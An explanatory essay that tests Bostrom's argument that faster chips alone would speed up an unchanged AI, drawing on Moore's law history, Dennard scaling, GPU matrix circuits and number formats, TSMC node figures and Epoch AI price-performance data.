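# Moore's law as a source of speedup for AI, and whether better hardware can replace better algorithms

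## The argument that faster chips would speed up an unchanged AI

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for any steady exponential improvement in computing hardware. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, described the trend in 1965. Writers on artificial intelligence have mostly used it to forecast when computers would have enough computing power to match a human brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) also used it to argue that once an AI had reached human level, better chips alone would take it beyond that level.

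Suppose that programmers stop work on the AI at that point, and that the AI learns nothing more on its own. Bostrom wrote that it "would still get smarter" if processor speed continued to increase. After 18 months its owners move it to hardware that is twice as fast, and it thinks twice as fast. A few more doublings give what he calls "weak superintelligence", an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. If "a few more" means three, the AI runs at sixteen times its original speed after six years and does a year's worth of thinking in about 23 days.

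Faster chips alone could make an unchanged AI only weakly superintelligent. Bostrom reserves the plain term "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He repeats the distinction in a 2005 postscript, where he says that a human mind copied into a fast computer would be weakly superintelligent, but that making it strongly superintelligent would require changes to its architecture.

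Bostrom also offered the case as a fallback. In the preceding paragraph he describes a feedback loop in which AIs help to build better AIs, and the case of the unchanged AI applies if that loop never starts. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the statistician I. J. Good's argument for such a loop, in which an AI that is better than people at designing machines designs a better successor, which does the same in turn. In Bostrom's case, human engineers supply the faster chips and the AI's program stays the same. His case also does not need the "speed explosion", a loop in which AIs design the chips that they run on. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the reverse case, in which AI systems improve only the software and the hardware stays the same.

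### The terms

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip is a small piece of silicon with many transistors wired together to perform calculations and store data. An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, such as a multiplication. Engineers rate chips in operations per second, written FLOP/s. Bostrom uses "op" more loosely, for signals crossing synapses in the brain as well as arithmetic in a computer.

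An algorithm is the procedure that a program follows. In most current AI systems, the procedure uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the two together make up a model. During training, developers fit the parameters to data. Inference means running the finished model. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for the US Congress, defines it as using a trained model on new data from outside its training set.

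Bostrom's condition that the AI be unchanged means that its parameters and algorithm stay fixed while someone replaces the hardware, so his argument concerns only inference. A company that uses the same new chips to train a larger model also benefits from Moore's law, perhaps more, but it ends up with a different AI.

### Three premises

The argument holds only if hardware keeps improving, the better hardware makes the same program run faster, and running faster amounts to being more capable. Each condition is an empirical question, and establishing one does not establish the next.

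Bostrom was more cautious about the first premise, that processor speed will keep doubling, than the passage about the unchanged AI suggests. He thought that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012. Processor speed might well go on doubling after that, he wrote, but one could no longer cite the law as a reason to expect it and would have to look directly at what physics allows. The unchanged AI starts to gain only after human-level AI exists, and Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscience would need something like fifteen years, again until 2012, to supply the necessary knowledge. So on his own dates, every doubling that would speed up the unchanged AI falls in the period for which he declined to rely on Moore's law. The first premise therefore needs evidence other than the law's past record, though this does not refute Bostrom, who also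 saw no direct reason why the doubling should stop in 2012.

The second premise is nearly a truism for a program that only does arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers it operates on. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of 47 chips that researchers had used for machine learning, found that peak operations per second doubled every 2.3 years, while the rate at which a chip can read its memory doubled only about every 4 years. If a model spends most of its running time on memory reads, its speed will follow the slower trend.

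The third premise depends partly on how intelligence is defined, since Chalmers stipulates that greater speed with no other relevant change does not count as greater intelligence. How much a faster system gets done is still a factual question, and the answer will vary with the task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose report is outlined in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers whether the instruments for sensing and handling the physical world would hold a fast thinker back. An AI chemist that thinks sixteen times as fast, for example, would still have to wait for the reaction to finish.

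### Three readings of Moore's law

"Hardware keeps improving" is itself ambiguous, because the law has meant at least three things.

The oldest reading of Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, counted components of all kinds, including resistors, at the number per chip that made each component cheapest to produce. Adding components to a chip spreads a roughly fixed cost over more of them, but past some point too many chips are faulty and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50 components per chip. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected 65,000 for 1975. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version in most textbooks today.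 Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore had by then also switched from counting components on the chips with the lowest cost per component to counting them on the most complex chips.

A later interpretation of Moore's law concerns the speed of a single processor. Tuomi dates it to the beginning of the 1990s, when people commonly took the law to mean that microprocessor power doubles every 18 months. The Wikipedia article *Moore's law* traces the 18-month figure to a prediction by David House, an Intel executive, not to Moore. Bostrom uses this version when he first states the law and again in his passage on the unchanged AI.

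The third reading, which Tuomi also places in the 1990s, concerns how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys. Bostrom adopted it in a note to the same paper. He observed that circuit density and chip speed had so far risen closely together, so it had mattered little which one people meant, but that computing power might in future grow by means other than smaller transistors. He therefore proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

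In a postscript from August 2000, Bostrom distinguished the speed of an individual processor from the amount of computing that a given sum can buy. The two had grown at the same pace historically, he wrote, but they "may come apart in the future". IBM was then working on Blue Gene, a supercomputer meant to exceed 10^15 operations per second by using a great many processors at once, without dramatically faster ones. Bostrom thought that estimates of when superintelligence will arrive should depend on how much computing one can buy for, say, 100 million dollars, rather than on the speed of each processor.

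In *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), Chris Mack, an engineer who worked for decades on chip printing, explains that until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. After that, shrinking them no longer brought both benefits together, and much of the further gain in performance came from putting several processors, or cores, on one chip.

This is a problem for the unchanged AI in particular. Most of Bostrom's paper is about when somebody will be able to afford a machine as powerful as a brain, and computing power per dollar is a sensible measure for that question. But doubling it doesn't necessarily produce an AI that "thinks twice as fast". If the same processor, at the same speed, costs half as much after 18 months, computing power per dollar has doubled on schedule. The AI's owner can now run two processors for the old price of one,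 but the AI thinks faster only if its work splits into parts that two processors can do side by side. If each step needs the result of the step before, the second processor stands idle.

Bostrom gave an answer in another part of the paper. He argued that brain-like computations are highly parallel, so many moderately fast processors will do if they are properly connected. Buying more processors makes such an AI faster, until the work cannot be divided further or the connections between processors become too slow. How much this speeds up the models people actually run has to be measured.

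Tuomi argues that the common versions of Moore's law never fitted the data, and that the law became popular partly because people could freely choose their interpretation and their evidence. Mollick (2006) sees it as several different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, with each revision making the law look more accurate than it was. Bostrom's argument can still hold, because it needs only a measured rate of improvement in the relevant quantity, whether or not that rate counts as a law. The criticism is a much bigger problem for anyone who puts the famous 18-month doubling time into a formula without checking it.

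### The arithmetic of doubling

The formula is short. If a quantity doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time. Moore's first projection is an easy check. A chip with about 64 components, doubling every year for ten years, ends up with 64 × 2^10 = 65,536, which is his 65,000. Where a source gives yearly growth instead, as a factor g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln g. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, puts the growth in 16-bit operations per second at 36% a year for machine-learning chips, so g is 1.36 and T comes to about 2.3 years.

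Small differences in T matter a good deal, because T sits in the exponent.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Moore in 1965, for components per chip | 32× | about 1,000× | about 1,000,000× |
| 18 months | Bostrom, for processor speed | 10× | about 100× | about 10,000× |
| 2 years | Moore in 1975, for components per chip | 6× | 32× | about 1,000× |
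| 2.3 years | Epoch AI, for operations per second on one chip | 4.5× | about 20× | about 400× |

An unchanged AI that gained the full benefit of its hardware would run about 100 times as fast after ten years at Bostrom's rate of one doubling every 18 months, and about 20 times as fast at Epoch AI's measured rate of one doubling every 2.3 years. After twenty years, the two speeds would differ by a factor of 25. Epoch AI's 2023 study gives a range of 2.1 to 2.6 years for the doubling time of the 32-bit trend, which implies a speedup of 14 to 27 times over a decade. A sixteenfold speedup would take six years at Bostrom's rate and a little over nine at Epoch AI's.

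These figures for operations per second are also peaks from the manufacturers' specification sheets, and real programs reach only a fraction of them. This doesn't affect the growth rate if the fraction stays the same from one generation of chips to the next, but if it falls, the program gains less than the table shows.

Bostrom used the same calculation to predict when hardware would match the human brain's processing power. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. His lower estimate for the brain, taken from the roboticist Hans Moravec's work on the retina, was 10^14, and his upper estimate, based on counting every synapse, was 10^17. Reaching the lower estimate required a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings, which would take six years at 12 months per doubling or nine years at 18 months. He therefore forecast that hardware would reach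 it between 2004 and 2008. The upper estimate required sixteen doublings, and he forecast that hardware would reach it between 2015 and 2024.

The lower forecast held up. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. A single chip is now faster on paper. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, at 2.5 × 10^15, though in 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the arithmetic usual in supercomputing. But Bostrom noted in the same postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence seemed to have occurred. The hardware was fast enough, on the lower estimate at least, but nobody had written the program to run on it. His argument about the unchanged AI avoids this difficulty only because he assumes that someone has already written the program.

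### Faster, more numerous, or longer at work

The owner of an unchanged model can use a faster machine to get answers sooner, as in Bostrom's example, but also to run more copies or to do more work on each problem. Suppose a model takes an hour to solve a certain problem on the old machine, and a new machine performs sixteen times as many operations per second, all of which the model can use. The owner can run the model sixteen times as fast and have the answer in just under four minutes. The owner can also run sixteen copies at the old speed and solve sixteen problems in an hour, or have one copy spend the full hour on a single problem and do what would once have taken sixteen hours. Each option uses the same number of operations per second, and the owner can combine them, such as by running four copies, each four times as fast.

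Extra speed brings forward an answer that the model would have reached anyway, while extra copies help more with many separate problems than with one hard one. Yudkowsky's report contrasts faster thought with more thought. One of its examples of how poorly human efforts can combine is the chess match between Garry Kasparov and "The World", which Kasparov won. Bostrom similarly denies that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. He gives the example that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By that standard, ten thousand copies of a human-level AI would not be a superintelligence merely because there were many of them, however useful they might be.

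Of these uses, only longer computation on each problem might produce an answer that the model could not have given before at any speed. It works only if the model can use the additional steps to improve its result, for instance by checking its work or trying another approach. Developers now build models with this in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists longer computation, which it calls inference-time scaling, among the recent sources of improvement in AI.

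The three uses also need different improvements in hardware. Cheaper computing is enough to run more copies, and to run a longer computation if the owner is limited by money. Bostrom's AI that thinks twice as fast needs a machine that completes each step sooner, and so does a longer computation that must meet a deadline, such as when a person is waiting at a screen.

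## How chips came to perform more operations per second

Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained in 1974 why smaller transistors could be faster while using less power. His rule, now called Dennard scaling, accounts for much of the growth in processor speed that Bostrom extrapolated, and for the end of that growth in the mid-2000s.

### Dennard scaling

In the usual kind of transistor, a control terminal called the gate sits on a very thin insulating layer above a channel of silicon. Charge on the gate lets current flow through the channel, and removing the charge stops it. The gate's capacitance, C, is the amount of charge it holds per volt. Each time the transistor switches, it uses energy proportional to CV², where V is the supply voltage. A chip's switching power is this energy times the number of transistors times the rate at which they switch.

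Dennard's rule is to shrink every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage too, by the same factor S. One generation of chips traditionally meant an S of about 1.4. The consequences follow step by step:

- Each transistor takes up 1/S² of its former area, so about twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.
- Capacitance falls by S. The gate has only 1/S² of its former area, but the insulator is S times thinner, which raises the capacitance of each unit of area.
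- The current I also falls by S. The time a transistor needs to switch is the charge on its gate divided by the current, or CV/I, so this falls by S and the transistor switches 1.4 times as fast.
- The energy per switch, CV², falls by S³, or about 2.7.
- Power per transistor is energy per switch times switching rate, so it falls by S³/S = S², to about half. Twice as many transistors at half the power each leave the power per unit of area unchanged.

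The same square of silicon therefore performs about 2.7 times as many operations per second without getting hotter. A factor of 2 comes from the additional transistors, which help only programs that can use them in parallel. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from faster switching, which helps every program, even one whose steps must run one after another.

Real chips followed the rule loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) showed that designers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s and only then lowered it in step with transistor size. Meanwhile, clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose about twofold per generation instead of 1.4-fold, because designers also improved the circuits and divided the work into shorter stages. Largely as a result, power per unit of area rose thirtyfold.

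According to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), clock frequency rose 200-fold between Intel's 386 of 1986 and its Pentium 4 of 2003, and performance on a standard benchmark rose 1,000-fold. That means benchmark performance doubled about every 20 months, so Bostrom's figure of 18 months was a fair description of the processors of his time. But part of that growth came from letting chips run hotter, which could not go on for long.

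### Leakage and the end of rising clock speeds

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still leaks through because some electrons have enough thermal energy to get across. This leakage current flows even when the transistor is idle, and it grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How steeply it grows depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't make the growth any less steep.

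In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, raising the threshold voltage by about 160 millivolts cuts leakage a hundredfold. For a simple circuit on a 90-nanometre process with a 1-volt supply, they calculate that the best threshold is 182 millivolts. One more shrink by Dennard's rule would lower the threshold to 130 millivolts, and at the same exponential rate that change alone would multiply leakage by about 4.5. That increase was too large, because leakage at the best balance of speed and energy was already about 30% of the power used for switching.

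Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage would have made chips slower, because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. From the 130-nanometre generation onward, supply voltages hardly fell. The gate's insulator also could not get much thinner. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) puts its thickness at several atoms.

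*Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) reports that voltage actually fell by about 15% per generation, whereas Dennard's rule requires 30%. If everything else scales as before, power per unit of area, calculated from the formula for power, rises by a factor of about 1.4 each generation, or doubles if the voltage does not fall at all. Silicon has to stay below roughly 100 °C, so designers had to stop raising the clock frequency or keep part of the chip idle at any given moment. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

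Processor clock speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz, or 4 billion cycles per second. In 2004, Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes that decision to the limit on power. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2006. Epoch AI also found no significant change in the clock speeds of AI chips between 2010 and 2023.

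Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones for parallel processing. Two arithmetic units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed, but use less energy because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage can fall by 30%, the two units together draw about half the power of the single one. Horowitz and colleagues add that distributing the numbers and collecting the results uses some energy, though usually not much, and that the application must have enough parallel work to keep the units busy.

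Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in current AI models, meets this condition very well. Each entry of the result is a sum that does not depend on the other entries, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on one multiplication at the same time. AI models could therefore keep gaining from new chips while programs with long chains of dependent steps gained much less.

### Where the gains of AI chips came from

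Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built for computer graphics and have thousands of small arithmetic units. Their gains in operations per second come from several sources, some of which will last longer than others.

More transistors account for the largest part of the growth in ordinary 32-bit operations per second. In Epoch AI's data up to 2023, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years. At that rate it grows 11-fold in a decade, while 32-bit operations per second grow about 20-fold. Clock speeds were flat, so the difference must come from better use of the transistors. The error ranges of the two rates overlap slightly, however, so the true gap may be smaller.

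A chip can hold more transistors if the transistors are smaller or if the piece of silicon they sit on, called a die, is larger. Dies have almost no room left to grow, because the machines that print the circuits can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time and the largest AI chips are already close to that. Manufacturers now join dies together instead. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, introduced in 2024, consist of two dies with a fast link between them. Epoch AI lists the B200, a Blackwell GPU, at 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, against 9.9 × 10^14 for Nvidia's H100 of 2022. The B200 is therefore 2.2 times as fast as the H100, but because the H100 has only one die, the gain per die is only about 1.1 times.

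Manufacturers can keep joining more dies together even when they can't make a single die any larger, but each additional die has to be manufactured, powered and cooled. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the rated power of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

GPUs also became faster through circuits specialized for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 as Tensor Cores. A general-purpose arithmetic unit on a GPU does one multiplication and one addition per clock step. The first Tensor Cores multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third to the result. The product has 16 entries, each a sum of 4 products, so each circuit performed 64 multiplications and their additions per step. Tensor Cores also avoid much of the overhead of general-purpose circuits,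 such as handling a separate instruction for each small calculation.

Shorter number formats arrived at almost the same time. A circuit for 16-bit numbers is smaller and faster than one for 32-bit numbers, and each number takes half the memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues give a rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Epoch AI's figures for the H100 make it possible to separate this effect from that of the matrix circuits.

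| Arithmetic on Nvidia's H100 | Operations per second | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general circuits | 6.7 × 10^13 | 1× |
| 16-bit, general circuits | 1.3 × 10^14 | 2× |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 9.9 × 10^14 | 15× |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 2.0 × 10^15 | 30× |

The matrix circuits alone make this chip about 7.5 times faster. On Nvidia's V100 of 2017, the first GPU to have them, the factor was about 4. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit matrix arithmetic is, on average across many chips, 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That gain equals about eight years of progress at one doubling every 2.3 years. According to Epoch AI, matrix circuits and shorter formats together account for about half of the overall improvement since their introduction.

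A model can move from general circuits to matrix circuits only once. After that, more speed requires more or larger matrix circuits, which need either more transistors or space taken from other circuits. Nvidia has also taken space from other circuits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the B200 performs 6.2 × 10^13 operations per second, slightly fewer than the H100, and Nvidia's 64-bit performance, which matters for scientific computing, has declined since 2022. Nvidia chose this tradeoff, since AMD's MI300X of 2023 reached 1.6 × 10^14 operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But Nvidia can't keep taking space indefinitely, because the general circuits occupy a limited part of the chip.

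Gains from shorter formats will run out sooner. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 already performs 1.4 × 10^16 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, about three times its 8-bit rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that these gains could continue. Switching to a shorter format also means that the AI is no longer strictly unchanged, because rounding its parameters from 16 bits to 4 produces a different model, even if it behaves much like the old one.

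These one-time gains explain most of an apparent disagreement about how fast GPUs improve. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.3 years, mentioned earlier, is for general-purpose 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch measures the added gains from matrix circuits separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found a doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit operations. They used 32-bit speeds for the years before Nvidia supported 16-bit arithmetic in hardware, and they counted the matrix circuits once these appeared. Over ten years, their doubling time gives a speedup of nearly 130 times, compared with about 20 times for Epoch's.

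"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes even faster progress, based on comparing recent GPUs in number formats that shrink from 16 bits to 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that changing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, even though a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one.

The 1.43-year figure is correct for the past, but it includes gains from the introduction of 16-bit hardware and of matrix circuits, neither of which will recur. One way to exclude those gains is to track only 16-bit matrix arithmetic. In Epoch AI's table, it rises from 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second on the V100 in 2017 to 2.5 × 10^15 on the Blackwell Ultra in 2025, a factor of 21 in about eight years, or a doubling every 1.9 years. Growth therefore stayed fast after matrix circuits were introduced, though these eight years also include the move to two dies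 and the shift of chip space away from other circuits.

### What a new manufacturing process adds

Fitting more transistors on a die of the same size takes a better manufacturing process. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple, gives its process nodes names such as N5, N3E, N2 and A14. The numbers derive from a length in nanometres (or, after an A, in ångströms, which are tenths of a nanometre), but they no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

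TSMC began volume production on N2 in the last quarter of 2025. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that TSMC expects an N2 chip to run 10 to 15% faster than one on N3E at the same power, or to draw 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. Transistor density rises by about 15% on chips that mix different kinds of circuits and by up to 20% on pure logic, the circuits that compute. N2 also introduces a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides, which reduces leakage.

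A16 is a version of N2 that supplies power from the back of the chip. Ohara (大原, 2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*, compares it with N2U, a smaller refinement that offers 3 to 4% more speed than N2 or 8 to 10% less power. A16 improves speed and power by more, but lacks N2U's 2 to 3% gain in logic density.

The next full step is A14, which TSMC plans to mass-produce from the second half of 2028. According to TSMC's figures of November 2026, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), A14 should be 14% faster than N2P, an improved N2, at equal power, or use 23% less power at equal speed. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* lists a density gain of 25% from one slide, and gains of 22% for transistors as drawn in the layout and 23% for logic from a separate comparison.

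That separate comparison also lists A14 as 50% more energy-efficient than N2P. This figure is relative to plain N2P, while the 23% cut in power is relative to N2P with NanoFlex, an option for mixing fast and low-power circuit blocks that by itself raises efficiency by 12%. Dividing 1.50 by 1.12 gives 1.34, or a 34% gain over N2P with NanoFlex. The 23% cut in power amounts to 30% more work per joule, which is close to that.

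If a designer moves an AI chip from N2P to A14 and keeps the same area and clock speed, the chip holds up to 25% more circuits. Each circuit draws 77% of its former power, so the chip's total power is 1.25 × 0.77 = 0.96 of what it was. The chip therefore performs up to 25% more operations per second at about the same power, whereas an ideal Dennard generation would have given 2.7 times as many operations. At this rate, the sixteenfold speedup in Bostrom's example would take more than twelve steps. The designer can also raise the clock speed, but only by giving up some of the power saving, while Dennard's rule provided both. The A14 figures are TSMC's own targets, and nobody can check them on a commercial chip before 2028.

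On-chip memory has improved less evenly than logic. Static random-access memory (SRAM) typically stores each bit in six transistors, close to the arithmetic circuits that use the data. Hardwareluxx reports TSMC's figures for SRAM density as a 6% gain from the N5 process to N3E, 11% from N3E to N2, and 28% for A14, which would bring density to about 48 megabits per square millimetre.

Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026), which relies on the South Korean outlet ETNews, gives the area of a single cell as about 0.021 square micrometres on N5, N3 and N2, and less than 0.017 on A14. Since the cell did not shrink between N5 and N2, the 18% gain in density over those two steps presumably came from the circuits around the cells.

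Because logic shrank faster than SRAM, SRAM took up a growing share of the chip. Moving a chip that is half logic and half SRAM from N3E to N2 would raise logic density by 20% and SRAM density by 11%, or about 15% overall, the same as TSMC's figure for mixed chips. A designer who wants to keep the same amount of memory per arithmetic circuit therefore cannot make full use of the gain in logic density. A14 will be an exception if it meets its targets, with SRAM density rising slightly faster than logic density.

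### Which trend to extrapolate

Between 1986 and 2003, Intel's transistor counts and clock frequencies both rose 200-fold, doubling about every 2.2 years. In AI chips, transistor counts and clock frequencies now grow at very different rates.

| Quantity, per chip | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | no significant change | about 1× |
| Transistors | 2.9 years | 11× |
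| Operations per second, general-purpose arithmetic | 2.3 years | 20× |
| 16-bit operations per second, with matrix circuits counted once they appear | 1.43 years | about 130× |

Anyone who extends Bostrom's argument to current hardware has to say which of these quantities they expect to keep growing. An AI that had to run all its steps in sequence would depend on clock speed and would gain very little from newer chips. A model that still runs in 32-bit arithmetic on general circuits could get a one-time speedup by switching to 16-bit arithmetic on matrix circuits. For a model that already uses both, the record supports expecting peak operations per second to double about every two years. That rate is per GPU, and GPUs have also become more expensive, so operations per dollar have grown more slowly.

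## What a computation costs, and how much of AI's growth the falling cost explains

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU cost $5,700 at its release in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Price-performance, the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, can therefore rise while chips become more expensive. Bostrom wanted to restate Moore's law in terms of price-performance, and an owner with a fixed budget depends on its growth to give an unchanged AI more computation.

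### Chips sold from 2023 to 2025

Venkat Somala of Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in August 2026. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold and divided the total by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Each chip counts in proportion to its share of the quarter's spending, so an excellent chip that hardly anyone buys has little effect on the average.

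To compare chips that use different number formats, the study multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, or 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar. The result is the same for 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Nvidia's B300 would score higher at 4 bits than at 8, because its 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate.

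The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, or about 9 × 10^10 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36 to 66%), which doubles price-performance every 1.7 years. Bostrom had suggested asking what 100 million dollars would buy. That sum now buys chips with a peak of about 9 × 10^18 operations per second, some 90 times his upper estimate for the human brain. This does not include the cost of servers and buildings.

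Price-performance grew very unevenly. Until mid-2024 it rose by only 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and the similar H200. The specifications Epoch uses for the pair stayed the same, and its estimate of the price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Buyers then moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the last quarter of 2025 one of these, the GB300, accounted for more than half of all spending and offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. On average, chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

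Three years of data with one big changeover are weak evidence of a trend. If the study had ended in mid-2024, it would have found almost no progress. Between the first quarter and the last, a span of two and three-quarter years, price-performance rose by a factor of 2.5, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because it uses all twelve quarters.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), an earlier Epoch AI estimate, implies a doubling every 2.6 years. For 32-bit arithmetic, studies have found doubling times of about 2.1 years for the GPUs common in machine-learning research and 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview still gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

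Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different kinds of arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations. According to its notes, AI training usually runs in shorter formats, so the real gains may be larger. A 32-bit series also leaves out the matrix circuits, where most of the recent improvement occurred. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra at 8 × 10^13 operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, only about 20% more than the H100, so by this measure a buyer who paid much more for it got less computation per dollar. The seventeenfold gain from the P100 to the H100 presumably includes matrix circuits and shorter formats, since doubling every 2.5 years would have given only about a fivefold gain in six years.

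The two studies also measure prices differently. In the earlier study of leading hardware, Epoch AI divided the launch price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusted for inflation with an index of producer prices in the data industry. The 2026 study uses the price of the chip alone, estimated from reported transactions, and adjusts with consumer prices. It also tracks the H100's price over time, which captures a gain that launch prices miss. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the same chip became 25% better value in constant dollars, partly through price cuts and partly through inflation.

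Sellers' margins also affect the comparison. Epoch prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but it prices Google's and Amazon's at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, because Google and Amazon designed them mainly for their own data centres. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times. An outside buyer would probably have paid more for them. If spending had shifted towards these chips, average performance per dollar would have risen even without technical progress.

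But that shift doesn't explain the 49%. For Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 alone, Epoch's quarterly figures show a rise by a factor of about 2.8 over the period, slightly more than the factor of 2.5 for all chips.

A longer comparison helps decide which rate to extrapolate. According to Epoch, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as much computation, so it is 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years that is again 49% a year. But the P100 had no matrix circuits, and adding them to Nvidia's V100 brought a roughly fourfold gain that no later chip can repeat. Without that gain, the improvement is about ninefold, or 28% a year. This correction is rough, and Blackwell's gain over the H100 came after matrix circuits were already standard. Any forecast from 30 to 50% a year is defensible, which over a decade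 compounds to between about 14 and 58 times.

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Doubling time | After ten years | Time to a sixteenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14× | 10.6 years |
| 37% | 2.2 years | 23× | 8.8 years |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 54× | 7.0 years |

The 90% interval of the 2026 study gives a ten-year gain of anywhere from 22 to about 160 times. The price of a given level of model performance has fallen much faster than any of these rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes this to competition and better algorithms as well as to hardware.

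### Whether smaller transistors still get cheaper

Moore's original claim was about the cost of each component. Manufacturers print chips on slices of silicon called wafers and charge by the wafer, so a new process makes transistors cheaper only if it increases their density by a larger factor than the price of a wafer.

Wafer prices are confidential, so most published figures are leaks or estimates. The Tom's Hardware article *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* reports figures from the analyst Ben Bajarin for the processors in Apple's phones. Over about ten years, the price of a wafer rose from $5,000 to $18,000, and the cost of a square millimetre of silicon rose from $0.07 to $0.25. For much of that time, transistor density rose fast enough to offset the increase. It rose by 86% in the step to 10 nanometres and 69% in the step to 7, but by much less in later steps.

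*TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a China Times report of a price above $30,000 per N2 wafer, about twice the price of N5. At $30,000, a wafer costs two-thirds more than the $18,000 for the previous process, while TSMC claims only 15% more transistors in the same area for a chip of mixed circuits. On these numbers, each transistor costs about 45% more on N2.

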